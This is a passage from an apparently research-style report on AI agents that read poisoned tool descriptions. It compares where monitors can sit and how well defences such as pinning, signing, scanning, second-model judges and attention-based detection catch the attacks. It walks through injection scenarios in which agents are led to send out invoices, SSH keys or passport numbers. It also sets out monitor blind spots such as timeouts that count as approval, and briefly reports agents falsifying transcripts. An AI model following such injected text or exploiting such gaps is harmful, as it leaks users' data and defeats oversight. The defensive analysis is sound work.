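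OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments but no payment. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without marking the removal. They did not investigate a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page analysis on the same day, 26 August. The two documents don't independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation and the investigators did not check OpenAI's claims.

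### Why detection counts are not incident counts

Estimating how common these attacks are requires knowing how many agents were in use, how many were attacked, and how many of those complied. The public cases provide almost none of this information. They were found because someone happened to look, usually a company that sells a product for detecting such attacks.

The number of attacks that go unnoticed is even less certain. A public record of the Postmark backdoor appeared nine days after the malicious version, but the package in the Forever Security case belonged to a campaign that had escaped attention for about two years. Both were eventually found, so we can't tell from them how many attacks remain hidden. Planted instructions may be even harder to spot because, as Google Cloud points out, an agent's instruction file can affect security without containing any exploit code.

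The attacks that come to light may also be unrepresentative. The Postmark and ClawHub cases relied on malicious code, which *TRUSTDESC* found to be rare in attackers' tools. Security companies may be better at finding malicious code than hostile text. A successful injection may leave only a series of permitted actions, as in Microsoft's invoice scenario, and a company that later discovers the leak may never connect it to a tool's description. The public cases are therefore weak evidence that attackers prefer malicious code.

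Vendors' figures are easy to mistake for numbers of victims. The ones below count quite different things.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 17% of skills (Bitdefender, reported by Unit 42) | Skills with malicious payloads among those the company analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks |
| 300 organisations (Koi) | An assumed 20% of the fake Postmark server's 1,500 weekly downloads, with each download treated as a separate organisation |
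| 2,388 organisations (Tenet, reported by Hackread) | Organisations with exposed Sentry identifiers, the details that software uses to send in error reports |
| About half of customers (Forever Security) | Customers that run a coding agent in the Downloads folder |

The first figure counts products on offer, and it differs from Koi's 11.9% at least partly because the two companies examined different sets of skills. The second is an estimate that Koi presents as guesswork. The last two measure exposure, meaning that an attack would be possible. The Forever Security figure is also hard to interpret, because the article's opening summary gives "half" as the share of companies whose employees use coding agents at all.

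Incident databases can mix demonstrations with real attacks, so counting entries without reading them can overstate the number of real victims. For example, the AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is a copy of Invariant Labs' report of an attack on its own test account.

Some cases are also more likely to be made public than others. A security company gains customers by announcing a new threat, while a business that has lost data through its own agent has good reason to keep quiet unless the law requires disclosure. Published totals can therefore overstate the number of known victims while understating the number of attacks.

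## Where can a monitor sit, and what can it see from there?

A monitor can sit in a gateway in front of the tool servers, in the harness's own permission checks, in a policy engine inside the agent's process, or in the operating-system kernel, the core program through which other software reaches files and the network. A monitor close to the model gets more information about why the agent is acting, but a monitor in the kernel can check more of what the agent does. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 kinds of action an agent can take. By their analysis, a basic gateway checks one of them, a harness checks five, and a monitor in the kernel could check 13.

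### The parts of a monitoring layer

A monitoring layer collects events, ties each one to an agent and a user, connects related events, decides whether something is wrong, and responds. Microsoft's invoice scenario would require all of these steps, because the only sign of the theft was the mismatch between the analyst's question and the data sent.

Collecting events starts with knowing which agents exist. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found agents that sent requests directly to model providers, so a list based on gateway traffic would have missed them. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* also describes a controlled test of a malicious skill for Claude Code. Commands in the skill sent out a login credential while the harness was still preparing the prompt. The model then refused to run the skill, so a log of its inputs and outputs would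 have shown a successful refusal even though the credential had already been sent.

The company also has to know who acted. When an agent uses an engineer's login, the service it contacts may record only the engineer's name. Levine and colleagues recommend recording the person who started the work, the agent that requested the action and the account the service accepted. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would also record which agent planned the action, which agent carried it out and which rules the system checked.

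Many companies apparently can't yet trace all their agents' actions to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *attribution gap* for calls that carry valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

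*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better records help an audit identify a misbehaving agent. The researchers ran groups of agents that communicated over A2A and two similar protocols, with one participant misbehaving. With the protocols' own logs, the audit scored 29.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed culprits and false accusations. The score rose to 95.5% when the evidence linked each agent's selection and messages to what other agents then did. The researchers could collect evidence from every agent, which a company usually can't do when some of the agents belong to a supplier.

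Linking evidence in this way is easier if each call carries a shared identifier. In *0033 Observability*, the Kubernetes project, which develops a widely used system for running software across many machines, has proposed passing along a trace of the request and the identity of the user who delegated the work.

The monitor can then connect events within a session. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such systems, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email. If the agent reads the records and immediately emails an outside recipient, that could be a data breach. The specification therefore has the monitor keep the user's original request, the earlier actions and their results, and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, and judge each new action against that history.

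Datadog built a detection of this type, which links a prompt that looks like attempted data theft to sensitive tool output in the same session. Levine and colleagues treat a match as a lead to investigate, because it doesn't prove that data left the company. Security teams may also want to compare agent events with events from other systems, which requires a common format. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, maps agent events to one that existing security tools can read.

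After reaching a decision, the monitor can raise an alert, block the action or *quarantine* the agent, which means cutting off its access to tools, data or other agents. An alert leaves the agent running. A block stops one action but, like a rejected approval prompt, leaves the hostile text in the agent's context. Quarantine stops the agent and the user's work, but it doesn't undo corruption that has already spread to other agents.

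Real systems offer finer choices. Errico's specification includes changing an action's parameters, asking a person, and deferring an action until more information arrives. The open-source monitor *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) can hold a call for human review and revoke an agent's access after repeated violations.

### Recording afterwards and checking beforehand

Yuan and colleagues point out that logging platforms such as Langfuse and Arize record tool calls but can't stop them. The records are enough for an investigation, but they don't help with an email that has already been sent.

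To stop an action, a monitor has to sit between the model's decision and the action's effect, and it has to answer quickly. AEGIS pauses the agent while inspecting each call. Its developers measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds on a local machine, compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond.

The system also needs a rule for what happens when the monitor doesn't answer. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, can send an agent's planned actions to an outside monitor before they run. According to Microsoft, the monitor has one second to reply, and the agent treats no reply as approval. Pangea, which makes such a monitor, says the customer configures what happens after a timeout. If actions proceed after a timeout, a monitor too overloaded to reply in time gives no protection. Under Errico's specification, deferred actions may not proceed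 when their time runs out.

A monitor that checks a tool call before it runs can't check the result, because the result doesn't exist yet. Pangea notes that Copilot Studio calls its monitor only before a tool runs, so the monitor doesn't scan tool outputs. Zenity, another supplier, lists the outputs of earlier tools among the data it receives with each new request. A poisoned result can therefore reach the model before it reaches the monitor, which can't act until the agent's next tool call.

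A company still needs a record to work out what happened and to find other agents that the text may have reached. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that a usable record must be trustworthy and must establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that the log never includes, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a log that lists the invoice agent's tool calls without their arguments can't show that the bank check contained thirty invoices.

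The monitor's records also have to be protected from later changes, since agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified parts of some transcripts. AEGIS signs each record and adds a *hash*, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous one, so anyone who checks the chain can detect an altered entry. It can't restore events that the monitor never received.

A record of a call also doesn't show what the call achieved. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit logs what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but doesn't verify whether the action succeeded.

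### A gateway in front of the tool servers

A gateway is a proxy between the harness and its tool servers. Products include agentgateway, Envoy AI Gateway and the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April. To add a gateway, a company mainly has to point the agent at the gateway's address instead of the tool server's.

The gateway receives the full content of each request it carries, including the tool's name and arguments. It also handles the tool definitions, so it can compare a new description with an old one. If all tool traffic has to pass through it, the agent's own code can't switch the check off.

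However, the gateway doesn't normally receive the conversation. Errico notes that the gateway gets the user's original request only if the harness passes it along. In the invoice scenario, a gateway in front of the outside tool would receive the bank check with the invoice summary attached. It could flag the summary as sensitive data, but without the analyst's question it couldn't determine whether someone had asked for the invoices to be sent. The gateway also can't see actions that don't pass through it.

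### The harness's own permission checks

Harnesses such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI check a tool call before running it. At that point the harness has the tool's name, the arguments and the session context. In the invoice scenario, a monitor here has the best chance of noticing the mismatch, because the question, the invoices and the outgoing call all pass through the same program.

The harness can check only the actions it dispatches, so when an agent runs a program, the harness can inspect the request but not everything the program then does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters using recordings of coding agents, 114 of which contained a violation of a project's rules. Controls that inspected tool calls detected 34–40% of the violations, and ActPlane, the group's own kernel-level control, detected 77.2%. Most of the difference came from indirect actions,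 since all the controls did about equally well when the agent broke a rule through an ordinary tool call. The violations were breaches of instructions such as running tests before saving a change, and the researchers wrote the test themselves, so the percentages don't measure protection against attackers.

### A policy engine inside the process

A company can also add a separate policy engine to the agent's process. The engine evaluates written rules before the agent calls a tool. Progent, a research system, uses rules about tool names and arguments, while NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall screen content in the same position.

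Sources disagree about how much such an engine can see. Errico says software built into the agent has the richest view of any position, including the user's request, the conversation, the model's reasoning and its memory. Toyoda and colleagues say the in-process design they studied sees only the values of a tool's arguments, not the tool's name or the session. The difference probably comes from how developers connect the engine. Code in the agent's process could access almost everything, but an engine can use only what the developers pass to it.

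Those connections take work to build and maintain. Microsoft gives this as a reason for its Agent Control Specification, which tries to define in one place when an agent should consult a policy and what information it should provide. Microsoft argues that controls are currently scattered across prompts, application code and the features of each framework. AEGIS supports 14 frameworks, but its developers say it doesn't cover calls made outside the client software it has modified.

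### The operating-system kernel

Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. eBPF, a Linux technology, lets a company run small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Falco and Tetragon use it to observe software of any type. ActPlane uses it to enforce rules on agents, and can refuse an operation, kill the process responsible or send the agent a message.

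The kernel provides file paths, network addresses and the history of which process started which. These can show that a process opened the user's SSH keys, as in the calculator attack, whatever tool the agent used. ActPlane can also connect events by labelling a process that reads a protected file, so that a rule can stop anything with that label from contacting an outside address. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.9% on recorded agent work and at most 8.4% when building the Linux kernel, a much heavier job.

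But the kernel has no information about which tool the model chose or what the user wanted, and it usually can't read encrypted traffic. It also handles the activity of every other program on the machine. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that tools that trace an agent's requests miss what happens in other processes, while kernel tools can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one without information about the agent's goal. In the invoice scenario, a kernel monitor would record a connection to an approved service that looks much like the one for any other bank check.

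For this reason, Errico's specification recommends a kernel monitor only as a backstop to a monitor that interprets tool calls. The kernel monitor enforces fixed prohibitions, such as never opening a certain file.

### Counting what each position checks

*Coverage* is the share of an agent's possible kinds of action that pass a point where a monitor can check them. Toyoda and colleagues worked out the coverage of eight designs, including one with no control and several that combine or extend the positions described above.

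| Design | Kinds of action checked, out of 15 | Further kinds that depend on the set-up | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Basic gateway | 1 | 3 | Content of the tool requests it carries |
| Gateway, with other network traffic blocked | 1, plus 1 prevented | 4 | The same |
| Gateway carrying all tool-server traffic, with other network traffic blocked | 3, plus 1 prevented | 4 | The same |
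| Harness permission checks | 5 | 1 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness checks and a gateway | 5 | 1 | Both of these |
| Policy engine inside the process | 5 | 1 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

"Prevented" means that something other than the monitor's rules, such as a network filter, stops the action altogether.

These figures come from analysis on paper. To test them, the researchers ran each design with a real harness called Pi and replayed the same 15 actions without a model, so that every control faced identical behaviour. Tracee, a separate sensor in the kernel, recorded what happened. This independent record was the *ground truth* they compared with each control's own log. They needed it because a control can't log an action that never reached it, so its log alone would make its coverage look complete.

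Together, a gateway and harness checks covered all seven tool calls in the test, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, the only kernel product in the test, checked seven of those eight actions and killed one of them, but it checked none of the tool calls.

ActPlane checked less than the kernel position allows because a kernel product receives only the events its *hooks* cover. A hook is a point in the kernel where a developer has attached a monitoring program. The figure of 13 assumes suitable hooks on everything the kernel handles. ActPlane has hooks for starting programs, using files and opening connections, among others, but in the test they didn't cover the channels that carried the tool calls. ActPlane also missed one network action because of a documented gap in its hooks. Version 0.1.8 loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers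 tried.

Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirm their analysis. That is fair for the gateway and harness designs, but for the kernel the test supports only an upper limit. No product has yet been shown to check all 13 kinds.

Five of the 15 kinds go unchecked in every design outside the kernel. A gateway, harness checks and a policy engine together can therefore check or prevent at most ten. Combining them still helps, because the harness supplies the session and the gateway supplies the exact request that went out. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that such combinations add information but no coverage. This is slightly too strong, since their table allows that a gateway might, in some set-ups, check two kinds that the harness doesn't. The limit of ten would still hold.

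A harness and a kernel monitor complement each other better. The only actions a kernel monitor can't see at all are those of tools that work purely in the harness's own memory, and the harness checks those. In the test, the harness covered seven tool calls and ActPlane covered seven other actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15, although nobody ran them together.

The evidence behind the table is narrow. The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 kinds, and just two of the five credited to the harness. The researchers developed the list of kinds in discussion with two AI models and didn't prove it is complete. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi, but only for the basic gateway.

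An action counts as checked if it passed a point where the control could apply a rule, whether or not the control judged it correctly. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules, though a dashboard may still describe the agent as governed. Microsoft also notes in the documentation that the toolkit doesn't connect actions that are individually allowed but harmful together. The toolkit could therefore check every call in the invoice scenario and allow them all.

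Gateways were the largest group of products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, probably because they are the easiest to add. But the same product can sit in more than one position. The study lists the Agent Governance Toolkit under three gateway designs, and Microsoft also offers it as a library that developers install within their agent frameworks. A buyer therefore has to ask what a product covers in their particular deployment.

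### Inside or outside the agent's runtime

The case for an independent monitor is that a control shouldn't depend on the thing it controls. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) compares such a monitor to a firewall, which runs outside the application it protects. If an attacker takes over the agent's *runtime*, the running program that contains the harness and its libraries, every control in that program may fail too. Traefik sells gateways, so it benefits from this conclusion, but research papers make similar arguments. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes its own system, argues that other code in the process can bypass a control that shares the agent's memory. A separate layer can enforce its rules on every request if it is the agent's only route to the model, tools and storage.

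A poisoned tool description changes the model's tool calls, but it doesn't rewrite the harness. In the invoice scenario, a permission check inside the harness would still work as written. Traefik treats hostile text and hostile code as much the same threat, but its argument is much stronger when the attacker has code running on the machine, as in the npm campaign that Socket reported, or when the agent can edit the files that configure its own harness. A sandbox that protects those files removes part of the risk without moving the monitor.

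The case for a built-in monitor is that many rules can be checked only in context. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that a monitor could in principle check from an agent's actions or the files it changes. For 73.6% of them, the text of the rule wasn't enough to check compliance. For instance, a monitor can't check a rule about running the full test suite without information about which command runs the tests. Some rules also depend on what the user has asked for in the current session. An outside monitor without this information will block too much or allow too much.

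The two aims conflict less if the agent's platform sends the context to a monitor that runs elsewhere. Copilot Studio does this for Microsoft Defender, which, according to Microsoft (2026), checks each tool call against earlier outputs and information about the user. Monitors from other companies, such as Zenity and Pangea, can connect in a similar way. OWASP is developing a standard for agents that includes hooks for consulting an external monitor.

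A monitor in this arrangement is only partly independent, because it relies on the platform to report every action, send accurate information and obey the monitor's decision. According to Microsoft, the data sent to an outside monitor also includes the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool. If a poisoned tool description has misled the agent, that explanation may repeat the attacker's reason, such as a false requirement for detecting fraud.

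ActPlane lets the agent, which knows the project, write rules for itself that the kernel enforces. The company loads its own rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but can't remove or weaken existing ones. A compromised agent might write useless rules for itself, but the company's rules would still apply.

The company can monitor only its own systems. When its agent delegates work to a supplier's agent over A2A, a gateway can inspect the messages between them but not the calls that the supplier's agent makes. *AgentKernel* identifies this limit in OpenFang, an existing system that enforces its checks only on the agents it hosts.

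## How can a poisoned tool be caught when it is loaded or changed?

A harness can check a tool's definition when it first loads the tool and again whenever the definition changes. Comparing the text with the version the user approved catches later changes, but not a tool that was malicious from the start. Catching such a tool requires judging the text itself, and no published method does that reliably for every tool. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

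### Comparing a definition with the approved version

The obvious defence against a rug pull is *pinning*, which means recording exactly what the user approved. When the harness first receives a tool list, it computes and stores a hash of each tool's description and schema. When it loads the list again, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and the harness can then warn the user or refuse the tool.

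Pinning needs no model and takes almost no time, but Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the twelve frameworks they audited compares the descriptions in a new tool list with those in the previous one. Those frameworks also request the list at most once per session, so a harness would have to keep the hashes between sessions to detect most changes, including the one in the WhatsApp attack.

Some separate products offer pinning, according to the companies that make them. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that uses hashes to track changes to installed tools. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes a wrapper that pins a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval of updates.

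Pinning can't help if the tool was malicious when the user first approved it, as in the calculator attack. The harness then stores a hash of the hostile description, and every later comparison matches. Pinning also covers only the definition, so a server can return hostile results or change its code without triggering a warning. Fogel reported a server that changed its text after three tool calls. A harness that compared definitions only at launch would have missed that change during the session.

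Legitimate updates also change the hash, so someone has to read the new text and decide whether to accept it. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) advises companies to review a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Under this rule, a reviewer in Microsoft's invoice scenario would have seen the new description before it took effect, but might still have accepted it because the text presented the theft as a fraud check.

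### Signing the definition

Pinning doesn't establish who wrote a definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that adds this information through digital signatures.

The tool's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it shares with clients. It writes a full definition of the tool, including the description, the schema, a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs it with the private key. The client uses the public key to verify the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, block it or display a warning.

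If the signature is valid, the client compares the tool with the version the user approved earlier. If the version number is the same but the hash is different, the client reports possible tampering and asks for approval again. It also asks for approval if the version number is higher. If the user approves, the client stores the new hash, version and permissions.

ETDI addresses rug pulls and impersonation. Bhatt and colleagues call impersonation "tool poisoning", which is narrower than the usual meaning. In their example, an attacker copies the name, description and claimed publisher of a trusted document scanner, so the user sees two identical entries. But the attacker can't produce the real publisher's signature without the publisher's private key. Signatures could also have exposed the fake Postmark server if clients had Postmark's real key and required a matching signature.

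A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed this exact text, but not that the text is harmless, since a provider can sign a hostile description it wrote itself. In the invoice scenario, the malicious developer worked for the firm that supplied the tool and might well have been able to sign the update with the firm's key. The company would still have been asked to approve the change under ETDI's second check.

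A tool's behaviour can also change while its signature stays valid, as Nik Kale, an engineer who works on AI platforms and security, points out in a 2026 guest post for VentureBeat. A provider might publish a harmless tool and weeks later alter the code on its own server to steal the data in each request, without changing anything the client verified. Kale compares relying on signatures to an early mistake with website certificates, which gave strong assurance of a site's identity but didn't show whether the site could be trusted.

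ETDI partly addresses this by allowing the signed definition to include a hash of the tool's *API contract*, a formal list of the requests its server accepts and the replies it gives. Any change to the contract then requires a new version. But a server can secretly copy data without changing the contract. Kale proposes that each tool declare which outside addresses it contacts, and that a proxy stop the tool if it contacts any others. He acknowledges that this would do little about a hostile description.

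Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype and argued from its design that it was secure, but they did not measure how many attacks it stops. The design would also need wide adoption. Providers would have to protect their keys, clients would have to enforce the checks, and users would have to read the approval requests carefully. Until most legitimate tools are signed, a client that blocks unsigned ones will block much useful software.

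### Scanning for text that looks like an instruction

Scanning can catch a tool that is malicious on first approval, because it examines the tool's wording and doesn't need an earlier version to compare it with. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that runs when a tool is loaded. It looks for wording typical of instructions, such as a command followed by the name of another tool or a web address. It also looks for encoded content and descriptions of unusual length. All three checks use fixed text patterns, so the scanner is fast and needs no model.

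The scanner checked the 95 tool descriptions in the study's 45 attack scenarios, and a scenario counted as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions. The false-alarm test used 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers, including GitHub's.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, out of 45 | Harmless descriptions flagged, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording typical of instructions | 20 | 6 |
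| Encoded content | 0 | 1 |
| Unusual length | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The first check accounted for every rejection. The other two added three false alarms and caught nothing new, so in this test the scanner would have done better without them.

Scanning misses attacks that aren't in the tool's description or don't look like instructions, which accounts for all 25 scenarios it missed. A poisoned result, for example, doesn't exist yet when the harness loads the tool. Microsoft recommends its own scanning product, Prompt Shields, for both descriptions and results, but its post gives no detection rates.

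Six of the nine flagged descriptions only referred the model to a related tool on the same server, for example by recommending a different tool for reading text files. Honest developers write such sentences because the model needs to know which tool to choose. A pattern that matches an attacker's redirection will often match these sentences too, which causes false alarms.

The result of 20 out of 45 is a poor measure of how much harm the scanner would prevent, because it gives equal weight to scenarios that often fooled models and scenarios that almost never did. Also, nobody had adapted the scenarios to this scanner.

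### When most tools are harmless

A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. The practical effect of a 7.2% rate depends on how rare poisoned tools are.

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 tool descriptions and one in 1,000 is poisoned. If the scanner's two rates held for each description, it would flag about 44 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 7,193 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are real would be

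44.4 / (44.4 + 7,192.8) ≈ 0.6%

The registry's staff would have to read about 163 flagged descriptions for each poisoned one they found, and they would still miss 56.

This is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of descriptions are poisoned and the two rates are shares of different things. The 44.4% is a share of scenarios, which average about two descriptions each, while the 7.2% is a share of individual descriptions.

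The result depends heavily on the assumed share of poisoned descriptions. If one description in ten were poisoned, about 41% of the flags would be correct. If one in 1,000 were poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04% for even half of the flags to be correct. A scanner like this is therefore much more useful for examining tools already under suspicion than for searching a large registry.

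It may also suit a small team. A team that installs 50 harmless tools should expect three or four false alarms. If the harness also pins the definitions, it only needs to rescan them when they change, so most of that work happens once.

### Asking a second model

A second language model can evaluate the meaning of a tool's description, so detection doesn't depend on particular wording. Jamshidi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5. The second model receives the user's request, a tool and its description, and classifies using the tool as safe or unsafe. If the result is unsafe, the system blocks the call and logs it.

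The group's attacks were subtle changes to tool descriptions that nudge an agent towards sensitive data. The researchers compared the second model against signed definitions, a rule-based filter that runs when the agent calls a tool, and all three defences combined.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless uses blocked | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% | 4.83 s |
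| Signed definitions | 47.0% | 8.2% | 5.07 s |
| Rule-based filter | 51.5% | 12.9% | 5.47 s |
| Second model | 63.6% | 18.8% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% | 6.45 s |

The first row isn't zero, presumably because the models sometimes declined on their own to use the tool. The second model was the best single defence, but it blocked almost one in five harmless uses. Signing made little difference, which is unsurprising because these descriptions were already malicious when the system first received them. The researchers note that integrity checks don't prevent the initial injection.

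The false-alarm rate is uncertain. In another of the study's comparisons, the second model blocks the same share of attacks but has a false-positive rate of 28.2%. The rate for all three defences together is 21.8%, which is hard to explain, since adding reasons to block a call shouldn't make the system block fewer harmless ones. In a third set of results, the rates are 19% for the second model and 22% for the full combination, so 19% is the more plausible figure for the second model.

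In that third set, unsafe tool calls occurred in 36% of trials with no added defence, 22% with the second model and 15% with all three. The test was synthetic, so the rates may not be the same in real deployments.

The study describes the check in one place as running before a tool's description enters the agent's context, and in another as judging the tool the agent has selected. Only the first arrangement would reliably expose a tool that shadows another, because the agent may never select the shadowing tool.

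The second model also reads the attacker's text, so that text might mislead it too. In this study, the second model belonged to the same general class as the model it was protecting. Jamshidi and colleagues recommend running the second model at first without letting it block anything, so that a company can measure the false alarms on its own tools before deciding how strict to be.

### Writing a new description from the code

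Ye and colleagues built *TRUSTDESC*, a system that discards the supplier's description of a tool and generates a new one from the tool's code. This removes hostile instructions without anyone having to recognise them. It also removes exaggerated claims that lead a model to choose the tool over a better one. Scanners tend to miss these claims because they contain no instructions.

The system first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and traces which other functions it can reach. A language model then removes code that the tool never uses. Next, the system deletes the programmers' comments, shortens long names and filters out promotional words, because an attacker could use any of these to influence the new description. A model then writes that description, which includes a summary of the tool, a list of its functions and a schema for its inputs.

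The last stage tests whether the description is true. The system turns each claim it can check into a small task, has an agent attempt it with the tool, and uses another model to judge the record. The first draft of one spreadsheet tool's description included the claim that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, so the system replaced the claim with a statement that the equals sign was required.

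To test accuracy, the researchers generated descriptions for 52 tools from 12 MCP servers and gave an agent 208 tasks. The agent completed 84.1% of them with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. Half of the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have favoured them slightly. Still, replacing the text didn't make the tools harder to use. One likely reason is that only 16 of the 52 tools originally had complete and detailed descriptions.

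Generating a description with Gemini 3 Flash took 25.7 seconds and cost $0.013, and the system has to do this only once for each version of a tool.

There is less evidence on security. The researchers collected seven publicly known attacks, five with explicit instructions and two with misleading claims. They read the new descriptions and found none of the hostile or misleading text, but they did not run an agent on them.

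They also had a model act as an attacker and rename parts of a tool's code over 15 rounds, so that the generated description would make agents prefer that tool to an otherwise identical one. Agents chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate didn't rise steadily, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the system resists this kind of pressure. The 67.4% round leaves some doubt, since an attacker needs only one version that works. The test also didn't measure whether an attacker could get a harmful instruction through.

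TRUSTDESC requires the source code and assumes that the code isn't malicious. It can't protect users from a poisoned result or from a program like the fake Postmark server. It also can't be used for a tool that runs on someone else's computer, where the user can't confirm which code is running. This excludes a large part of the market. The researchers dropped eight of their 20 randomly chosen servers because they were remote or required a paid account. The outside tool in the invoice scenario would also have been excluded.

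### Looking inside the model

The methods so far examine what a supplier provides. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how the supplier's text affects the model's decision. It runs after the model chooses a tool call but before the harness carries it out.

MindGuard uses *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the model as it produces the next one. The researchers found that in a normal call, attention goes mainly to the user's request and the definition of the tool the model is calling. When a poisoned description has caused the call, a lot of attention also goes to a tool the model isn't calling. This pattern is what one would expect from tool shadowing, the variant MindGuard is designed to catch.

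The system divides the prompt into parts, such as the user's request and each tool's definition. It discards tokens that attract attention whatever the content, then adds up the squared attention from the tool call to each part. For every tool the model didn't call, it computes

anomaly ratio = influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the source. For example, if the uncalled tool has an influence of 0.6, the request 0.2 and the called tool 0.3, the ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2, which is above a threshold of 0.9. MindGuard calculates the ratio separately for the called tool's name and its arguments, so it can detect an attack that changes only an argument, such as the recipient of an email.

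The researchers tested MindGuard on five small open-weight models, two of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. The poisoned calls came from the MCPTox benchmark, and the harmless ones came from a separate dataset with no poisoned tools. *Average precision*, which summarises the share of flagged calls that are really poisoned across all thresholds, was between 94% and 99%. It fell to between 82% and 98% when the harmless calls came from prompts that contained a poisoned description the model had ignored. When MindGuard correctly flagged a call, it also identified the right tool at least 95% of the time. The check added less than a second.

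The threshold determines the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | Harmless calls flagged, no poisoned tool present | Harmless calls flagged, poisoned tool present but ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 7.5% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
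| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

These rates are much better than the text scanner's, although the tests aren't comparable. But if attacks are rare, most flags could still be false alarms. MindGuard flagged none of 479 harmless calls at the highest threshold, which is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, if one call in 1,000 were poisoned, only about one flag in eight would be correct.

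MindGuard also excludes calls to the poisoned tool itself, because Wang and colleagues assumed that ordinary permission checks would stop them. That assumption fails in the calculator attack and the invoice scenario, where the malicious tool already had approval. The exclusion would also leave out about half of the successful attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The anomaly ratio doesn't cover poisoned results either, because it compares only tool definitions.

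The researchers acknowledge that attention doesn't strictly measure cause, so they can't guarantee detection. They give a heuristic argument, not a proof, that an attacker would struggle to change a decision without attracting attention.

The largest practical obstacle to using MindGuard is that it needs the model's attention weights, which are available only to whoever runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model could use it, and so could a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI on its own systems. A customer who uses a commercial model through an API receives only the output, and would depend on the provider to run the check.

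## How can a monitor tell that one agent is corrupting others?

A monitor can tell that one agent is corrupting others only if it connects the messages between agents with what each agent does next. Watching each agent separately often isn't enough, because every agent can stay within its usual behaviour while their combined actions do harm. Researchers have tried labelling messages by source, having a language model judge them, learning what normal communication looks like, and checking the record against fixed rules. The best detectors stop most attacks on small groups of agents in the laboratory, but they need information that an outside vendor can get only with the operator's help.

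### Why one sensor per agent is not enough

Suppose a company's travel team uses three agents, and an employee asks whether a hotel has a gym. The hotel's web page contains hidden instructions.

| Agent | What it does | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reads the hotel's page, then asks the records agent to send the hotel the guests' passport details | It reads hotel pages all day, and hotels often need these details |
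| Records | Looks up six passport numbers and passes them to the mail agent | It does this for most bookings |
| Mail | Emails the numbers to the address it received | It writes to hotels every day |

A sensor on the mail agent would record an ordinary email to a hotel. The email is suspicious because a question about a gym ended with passport numbers leaving the company, but neither the records agent nor the mail agent received that question.

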